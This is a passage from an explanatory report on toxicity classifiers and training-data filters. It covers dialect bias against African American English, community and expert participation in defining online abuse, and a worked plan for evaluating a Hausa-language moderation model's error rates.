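Suppose two language models never write anything toxic. Model A writes 10% of its answers in AAE, and model B, trained on filtered data, writes none. The classifier that grades them wrongly flags 20% of harmless AAE answers and 4% of other harmless answers. Model A's apparent toxicity rate is then

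$$0.1\times 20\%+0.9\times 4\%=5.6\%$$

while model B's is 4%. Model B looks nearly 30% less toxic, although the only difference is that it has stopped writing AAE. If the same classifier filtered model B's training data, its mistake has produced the apparent improvement.

A grader can reveal the filter's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 100 harmless texts. A grader that wrongly flags a random 10% of harmless texts would pass about 90 of them, and a developer could see that something was wrong. A grader identical to the filter would flag all 100 and seem to confirm the filter's judgement. A different classifier trained on the same labels would probably fall somewhere in between.

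Welbl and colleagues faced this problem when they filtered their training data with Perspective, which they chose because it most closely matched the automatic test. They filtered outputs with a separate classifier to avoid the overlap, but it had also been trained on Jigsaw's comment data. Their human raters provided a more independent check and showed that the scores exaggerated the toxicity of answers to AAE prompts.

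Similar errors can arise when a model is trained to answer questions. Developers often use reward models, which score possible answers so that training can favour the better ones. Haq and Saldías cite research by Mire and others which found that reward models tended to score AAE lower than other text and were about 4% less accurate on it.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that such errors grow as they pass from filter to model to test, but they didn't measure the growth. There is good evidence for the individual steps, but no study described here follows the same texts through a whole cycle, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

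### Is filtering worth the cost?

A model trained on less abusive text produces less of it, as human raters have confirmed, but it may also get worse at recognising abuse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes this trade-off. Welbl and colleagues found a modest version of it. A toxicity classifier built on their most strictly filtered model had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model.

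In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for leaving some toxic text in the training data. They trained billion-parameter models on the C4 dataset plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic writing, but they also developed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to steer them away from it afterwards. With steering, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the one trained on C4 alone.

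This argument is for keeping abusive text in the training data, not harmless African American English. The models were also far smaller than current ones. The argument still weakens the case for strict filtering, because a developer who plans to detoxify the model later may gain little from removing every rude page first.

Filtering seems to work better against dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats gave models lasting protection, even against attempts to retrain them. Filtering out toxic text has not had the same lasting effect. One plausible reason is that making a weapon requires specialised information, while composing an insult takes only ordinary English.

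How much training text a toxicity score removes depends mostly on the threshold. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to web text that mentioned well-known people. Perspective with a threshold of 0.8 removed 0.11% to 0.13% of the mentions, with almost no difference between men and women or between people of Western and post-colonial origin. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

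Filters that select for "quality" by comparing pages with Wikipedia or with links popular on Reddit removed between 11% and 45% of the text, far more than a high-threshold toxicity filter, but left most of the toxic sentences in place. The study didn't examine dialect, so a high threshold could still remove a disproportionate share of African American English (AAE), though it would remove little text overall. At a threshold of 0.05, the harm is large and well documented, and checking the model's outputs gave better results. An output filter can also wrongly block AAE, but a developer can correct it without retraining the model.

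### What do developers do now?

Outsiders know little about how the leading developers filter their training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models released up to 2024. They found that the developers of Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the open model OLMo reported using toxicity classifiers. Llama 3's developers detected toxic text but didn't remove it at that stage. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 didn't mention any strategy for filtering out harmful text, though the developers may have had one.

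Even the reports that mention filtering often give few details. In its Gemma report, Google says only that it used "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content", without giving a threshold or a count of what the filters removed. The makers of Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, published their filters and checked how the toxicity classifier treated different dialects of English.

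According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple filters that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from particular sites or pages with explicit profanity. If so, few current models have lost as much text as Welbl and colleagues removed in their strictest experiment. But profanity filters work much like the C4 word list, which removed a far larger share of the pages classed as AAE than of other pages.

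## What can communities and domain experts change?

To fix a filter, developers have to know which texts it gets wrong, and the people it misjudges often know this best. Communities and domain experts can help define the harm, choose the texts, label them, write the policy given to a guard model, set the threshold, review the errors and hear appeals.

Communities and domain experts can contribute lived experience, which comes from belonging to a group or being a target of abuse, and domain expertise, which comes from training or work in a field such as linguistics, law or clinical practice. Some people have both. A transgender user may recognise a veiled insult that a lawyer would miss, while the lawyer knows whether a threat breaks the law. A linguist can show that "she be working" is regular grammar, but may not know how a joke sounds to the people who tell it. A child psychologist may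 see grooming in a friendly conversation that the targeted child enjoys.

### Defining the harm and finding examples

In *The Uli Dataset* (2023), Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues began by asking what counts as gendered abuse in India. They interviewed more than 30 activists and researchers who work on gender and minority rights in South Asia. Four members of the team then spent three months labelling small batches of tweets and revising the definition of gendered abuse.

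In trial runs, annotators disagreed partly because each imagined a different sender and recipient. The team therefore asked separately whether a post would be gendered abuse if aimed at a woman or an LGBTQ person, and whether it would be abuse even if it were not aimed at one. For about a quarter of the 23,266 posts, at least one annotator answered the two questions differently. The paper appears to swap its explanations of these questions, so confusion may account for some of the difference.

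Communities can also identify harms that involve no offensive wording. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues asked 36 people who knew Pakistani, Indian or Bangladeshi culture to suggest prompts for image generators and discuss the results. Images for Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi text. Pictures of a Dalit family celebrating Diwali showed upper-caste customs, and prompts about "South Asia" tended to produce scenes that Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants saw as Indian. Participants therefore objected to hierarchies within the region as well as to Western stereotypes.

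Local knowledge also matters in choosing which texts to label. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages. Native speakers suggested search terms, and social media influencers asked their followers to add more through an anonymous form. The first search in Hausa still returned mostly harmless tweets, because some terms are insults only in certain places. "Aboki", for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Native speakers then picked out likely abuse by hand before the main labelling began.

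For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) relied entirely on 13 local fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya to find the posts. The Brazilian fact-checkers drew on WhatsApp groups, which outside researchers can't easily search. One Kenyan post said that "such horrible things can only be found in Luo Nyanza". An outsider might not know that the Luo are an ethnic group, or that the remark could encourage retaliation against them.

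The fact-checkers collected 20,297 passages of extreme speech. This kept their workload manageable, but the collection contains no harmless posts, so nobody can use it to measure over-flagging.

### Do the labels change?

Most of these projects produced new labels without checking how other annotators would have labelled the same texts. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, where three pools of American crowd workers rated the same 25,500 comments from news sites. Two thirds of the comments came from searches for mentions of African American or LGBTQ people. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool belonged to neither group. Each comment got ratings from five people in each pool.

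The average differences were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If LGBTQ raters had called 10% of the comments toxic, the control raters would have called about 9.6% toxic. The gap between the control and African American pools could be due to chance, but they differed more on threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

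The pools sometimes reached opposite verdicts on the same comment. All the control raters but none of the African American raters objected to a sarcastic remark that a man wasn't "brown enough" to be called a terrorist. The reverse happened with a comment that noted a killer was black and the victims white, and ended "Jus' sayin'".

Each specialised pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale for about 12% of comments. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which the averages matched. But the averages of two groups of five raters from the same pool would sometimes differ by a point too. Goyal and colleagues don't report how often, so we don't know how much of the 12% is due to the raters' identities. The comments were also mostly about the two groups rather than written by their members,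 so the study shows little about dialect.

Local annotators can change a dataset's categories as well as how its messages are classified. Two Kenyan fact-checkers disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and Kalenjin were ethnic minorities. One said they were, because most other ethnic groups opposed them. The other pointed out that they were the two largest groups and well represented in positions of power. The team added a category, "large ethnic groups", which became the most common target in the Kenyan data, with 2,273 messages.

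Even experts often disagreed about how severe a passage was. When a second fact-checker labelled a passage, the two chose the same level 63% of the time, but only 19% for "dangerous" speech. The definition of "dangerous" depends partly on the speaker's influence, but the second fact-checker saw only the text, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Do the models improve?

Goyal and colleagues trained a separate model on each pool's labels. The table gives each model's AUC, with Perspective's for comparison. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

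| Model | Made-up sentences | HateCheck | News-site comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control labels | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ labels | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American labels | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels performed best on HateCheck but worst on news comments. Ordinary annotators had labelled the news comments, so the model could lose points where LGBTQ raters disagreed with those annotators. All three models beat Perspective on HateCheck, though Perspective had far more training data.

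The LGBTQ labels also helped the model rank harmless sentences containing "queer" or "homosexual" below toxic ones. The African American labels made this ranking worse for "gay" and "queer" but better for "muslim". A developer therefore can't assume that recruiting one marginalised group will reduce errors affecting another.

The best model on AfriHate, trained on all the languages together, had an average F1 of 0.78. GPT-4o reached about 0.71 with 20 labelled examples and 0.62 without any. But the best model's F1 for hate in Yoruba was only 0.12, compared with 0.53 for GPT-4o, probably because the Yoruba data contained so few hateful tweets. Muhammad and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on outsiders' labels, so they can't show how much the native speakers' knowledge contributed. Other developers have begun to use the data, and *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) includes it in tests of models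 adapted to African social media.

The fact-checkers' data provide better evidence that local examples matter. A model trained on English passages from Kenya identified 74.5% of the dangerous English passages from Kenya but only 18.8% of those from India. Both sets were in English, so a language barrier can't explain the drop. (Maronikolakis and colleagues call these figures F1 scores. But in the same kind of table, a program that always answers "derogatory" gets 100 for that category, so the figures must be the share of passages identified.)

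### Who writes the policy?

Communities can change a guard model's definition of harm by rewriting its policy, without labelling thousands of texts. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) tested a way to draw up such rules for chatbots. They worked with women and with Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people in the United States, and gave experts and community members different tasks.

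First, four experts per group, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, listed themes and examples of abuse against that group. The researchers used the themes to generate conversations in which a chatbot gave questionable answers, then chose ambiguous conversations. Next, 44 community members rated these conversations and discussed them in eight focus groups. The researchers turned the discussions into rules, which experts then reviewed.

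This division of labour uses expertise to find material and lived experience to judge it. But the researchers, all at Google DeepMind, picked the conversations and wrote up the rules, so they influenced both what people discussed and how their answers became policy.

Rules can also vary by place. Suppose a platform bans insults based on ethnicity or region. A Nigerian group could add a note on the two meanings of "aboki", some examples of each, and an instruction to send unclear cases to a person. The platform would then test the revised rule on posts that people from both regions had labelled, including posts the group hadn't seen while writing. The test is essential because a model that processes a language poorly can misapply even a clear policy.

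Local rules can also protect political speech. The fact-checkers usually classed attacks on politicians, the state and major news outlets as "derogatory", and the researchers think posts in that category should generally stay up.

Whoever controls the text the model receives still has the final say. A platform could accept the Nigerian group's addition and delete it a week later. A government could press for a rule against insulting officials, and users would notice only that their posts had disappeared. To share power, a platform would have to publish every version of the policy and let the community block changes to its part.

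Without such limits, a few people's choice of words can spread widely. According to *Desired behaviors*, researchers at Anthropic chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as their goals for AI in 2021, partly because the words were "simple and memorable". OpenAI and DeepMind then used the same list with one word changed.

### Thresholds, errors and appeals

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose that a score really is the probability that a post is harmful. If wrongly flagging a harmless post has a cost of *F* and missing a harmful one has a cost of *M*, flagging is the better choice when the score is above

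$$t=\frac{F}{F+M}$$

The threshold for flagging a comment should be 0.2 if missing a toxic comment is four times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, and 0.8 if the reverse is true. Engineers can do this calculation, but they have no special authority on how bad each error is.

The people interviewed for Uli, a tool they were helping to design, accepted over-flagging of hate speech because the tool would hide posts only from the person using it. They might have chosen a higher threshold for software that deletes posts for everyone. A platform that used their threshold to delete posts could silence many harmless writers.

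After launch, community members can read samples of the posts that the system got wrong. A linguist might notice that most of the wrongly flagged posts share a spelling or grammatical feature. Reviewers also need to see harm that the system missed, but appeals won't reveal much of it because writers file them when a platform removes their posts. Reports from people targeted by abuse help fill this gap, though those who are frightened or discouraged may not file any.

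Someone who understands the writer's language and group should hear appeals and have the power to restore the post. If the same model reviews the appeal, it may repeat its mistake.

### Did anything change for users?

A project can improve labels without improving a model, and a better model may never reach anyone. The table keeps these results apart.

| Project | Labels or rules | Model | Measured effect on users |
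|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Small average differences, large ones on some comments | Mixed results | None |
| AfriHate | New labels in 15 languages | New classifiers, with no comparison to outsiders' labels | None |
| Maronikolakis and colleagues | New labels and a new target category | New classifiers that worked poorly across countries | None |
| Uli | New definition, and labels in three languages | New classifiers, with average F1 scores of up to 0.90 | None, though the team built the data for a browser tool |
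| STELA | New rules for chatbots | No retrained model | None |
| Qadri and colleagues | A list of failures, no training labels | No retrained model | None |

These projects didn't measure whether fewer people lost harmless posts or received abuse, so the last column doesn't show that participation fails. Muhammad and colleagues warn against using models built on AfriHate to remove posts automatically, because the risk of false positives is high. They want native or near-native speakers to stay involved in the decisions.

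Routing Arabic posts by dialect changed how Meta treats users' posts, but without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective's failures to draw up ten requirements for whatever replaces it.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A permanent record of the model version, data and metric behind each result |
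| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops being valid |
| Contextuality | Scores that take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how much people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source software, free of any one vendor and separate from what it evaluates |
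| Transparency | Model weights, training data and labelling instructions that outsiders can audit |
| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity written with affected communities, with their disagreements kept |
| Accountability | Continuous audits by outsiders, with published findings and fixes |
| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions, so that no single withdrawal ends the service |

A tool can be independent of its vendor, so that researchers can keep running and repairing it after the vendor loses interest. Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, began inside Meta but moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. No such organization took over Perspective. A tool can also be independent of the systems it grades. An open-source classifier would still lack this second kind of independence if a developer used it both to filter a model's training data and to grade the model.

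Legitimacy is about who defines toxicity and how. Hartmann and colleagues want an open, documented process that includes affected communities. They don't require consensus, but they want the record to show which groups disagreed about which targets, and to be shared with whoever uses the scores.

A tool can meet one of these two requirements without the other. Anyone can run Detoxify, but it uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. STELA's rules came from community discussions, but an AI developer organised those discussions.

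No classifier that Hartmann and colleagues examined met both the reproducibility and the validity requirements. They haven't tested a system that meets all ten requirements. Some of the requirements conflict with privacy because they call for data about speakers and annotators. Hartmann and colleagues admit that the list mainly reflects researchers' priorities and may leave out those of affected communities.

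### Objections to participation

Consulting "the community" may mean consulting its most powerful members. In Bangladesh, where 98% of people speak Bengali, a platform designed for the average user would tend to follow the views of urban Bengali men, as Sultana, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Civics-oriented Approach to Understanding Intersectionally Marginalized Users' Experience with Hate Speech*. They interviewed 18 people, nearly all women, half of them from Indigenous minorities such as the Chakma and Garo. A Bengali annotator might not see "upajati", a derogatory word for these minorities that translates as "sub-nation", as an insult.

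The projects above have similar gaps. Both Kenyan fact-checkers were men, though their data include 396 messages aimed at women. Most of Uli's annotators lived in large cities. Qadri and colleagues required participants to speak English, and 17 of the 36 were academics. No small group can represent everybody, but project teams can publish who took part and look for the people they missed.

People in well-chosen groups still disagree. Uli's annotators were all active in gender and sexual rights work, but they agreed little on whether English posts were abusive when aimed at a woman or an LGBTQ person (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26). Agreement was much higher on whether Tamil posts were explicit or aggressive (0.72). The published data include each annotator's answers, so later users don't have to treat a majority vote as the community's view.

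The work can be distressing, and companies don't always want to pay for it. Start-ups and moderation vendors told Shahid and colleagues that large technology companies often wanted their tools and datasets only for free. STELA paid participants $75 an hour. Uli's team paid annotators by the number of posts, let them skip posts or leave, and credited nearly all of them as co-authors. Four of the original 20 annotators left before the end.

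Researchers can also limit how much abuse people have to read. Goyal and colleagues limited comments with a Perspective score above 0.6 to 30% of their dataset. But this limit also reduces the number of harmful examples, and Perspective can't screen out abuse it fails to recognise.

A more basic objection is that consultation can make a company look accountable without giving anyone else power. Qadri and colleagues call their study "community-centered rather than participatory" because the researchers decided which images people saw. Participants with real power could reject the definition, delay a launch or stop the use of their data. Smart and colleagues go further and argue that institutions should transfer resources and technical knowledge to language communities so that the communities can do this work on their own terms.

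Cost is also a fair objection, though it is often weaker than it sounds. STELA's 44 participants received $6,600 in total, which doesn't include experts, moderators or staff time. Uli's team chose to label about 8,000 posts per language because of its budget, and says the same approach might not have worked with ten languages. AfriHate covers 15 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

Goyal and colleagues suggest using raters from targeted groups mainly for comments that mention those groups. Crowdsourcing companies can recruit these raters more easily than they can recruit activists, but belonging to a group doesn't give someone an activist's or a linguist's training. This approach also works badly for languages whose speakers rarely use crowdsourcing sites. Muhammad and colleagues, for example, had to find and train their own annotators.

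### A plan for one system in one language

Suppose a Nigerian forum with 100,000 Hausa posts a month uses a guard model to hide ethnic and religious abuse. It could evaluate the system as follows:

1. The forum pays a panel of Hausa speakers that includes women, religious minorities and people from different regions. With help from a linguist and a lawyer, the panel defines the harm and gives examples. The forum publishes the definition and agrees not to change it without the panel's consent.
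2. The panel discusses the cost of each kind of error and helps to choose the threshold, using posts that won't appear in the final test.
3. Staff record the exact model, policy and threshold, and keep them fixed during the test.
4. Staff draw one random sample of the posts that the model hid and another of those it left up. A keyword search wouldn't be enough, because it would miss abuse that uses unfamiliar words.
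5. At least five Hausa speakers from different groups label each post. They see the earlier conversation but not the model's verdict. The linguist can explain an expression but can't overrule a vote, and the lawyer advises only on posts that may be illegal.
6. The forum's usual annotators label the same posts separately, to show whether the panel's knowledge changes the labels.

The next step is to calculate the error rates. In this invented example, a majority vote decides each label, but the forum keeps the individual votes.

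| | All posts | Posts labelled | Harmful posts in sample | Estimated harmful | Estimated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 5,000 | 500 | 200 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Left up | 95,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 1,900 | 93,100 |

The estimates scale each sample up to the group it came from. For example, 40 of the 2,000 visible posts were harmful, or 2%, and 2% of 95,000 is 1,900. The two error rates are therefore

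$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{3{,}000}{3{,}000+93{,}100}\approx 3.1\%$$

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{1{,}900}{1{,}900+2{,}000}\approx 49\%$$

Counting errors directly in the 2,500 labelled posts would give a false positive rate of 13% and a miss rate of 17%. Both rates would be wrong, because the samples contain a much larger share of the hidden posts than of the visible ones.

The miss rate is also uncertain because it depends on only 40 harmful posts. Allowing for chance in the sample of visible posts, it could plausibly be from about 40% to 56%. If staff had labelled only 500 visible posts and found ten harmful ones, the range would have been about 31% to 63%. To compare groups, such as posts about Christians and posts about Muslims, the forum would need a large enough sample of each.

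The panel then reads the errors and sorts them by cause, such as unfamiliar slang or missing context. If it revises the policy, staff test the new version on posts the panel has not seen.

To test whether users benefit, the forum could randomly assign discussion threads to the old or new policy for a month. It would compare how many hidden posts it restored on appeal, how many abuse reports the panel upheld, and whether people from targeted groups kept posting.

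The published report should give both error rates with their ranges, the number of posts they are based on, the definition of harm, the composition of the panel and what its members disagreed about. If the forum published only the false positive rate of 3.1%, readers wouldn't learn that the model missed about half of the abuse.
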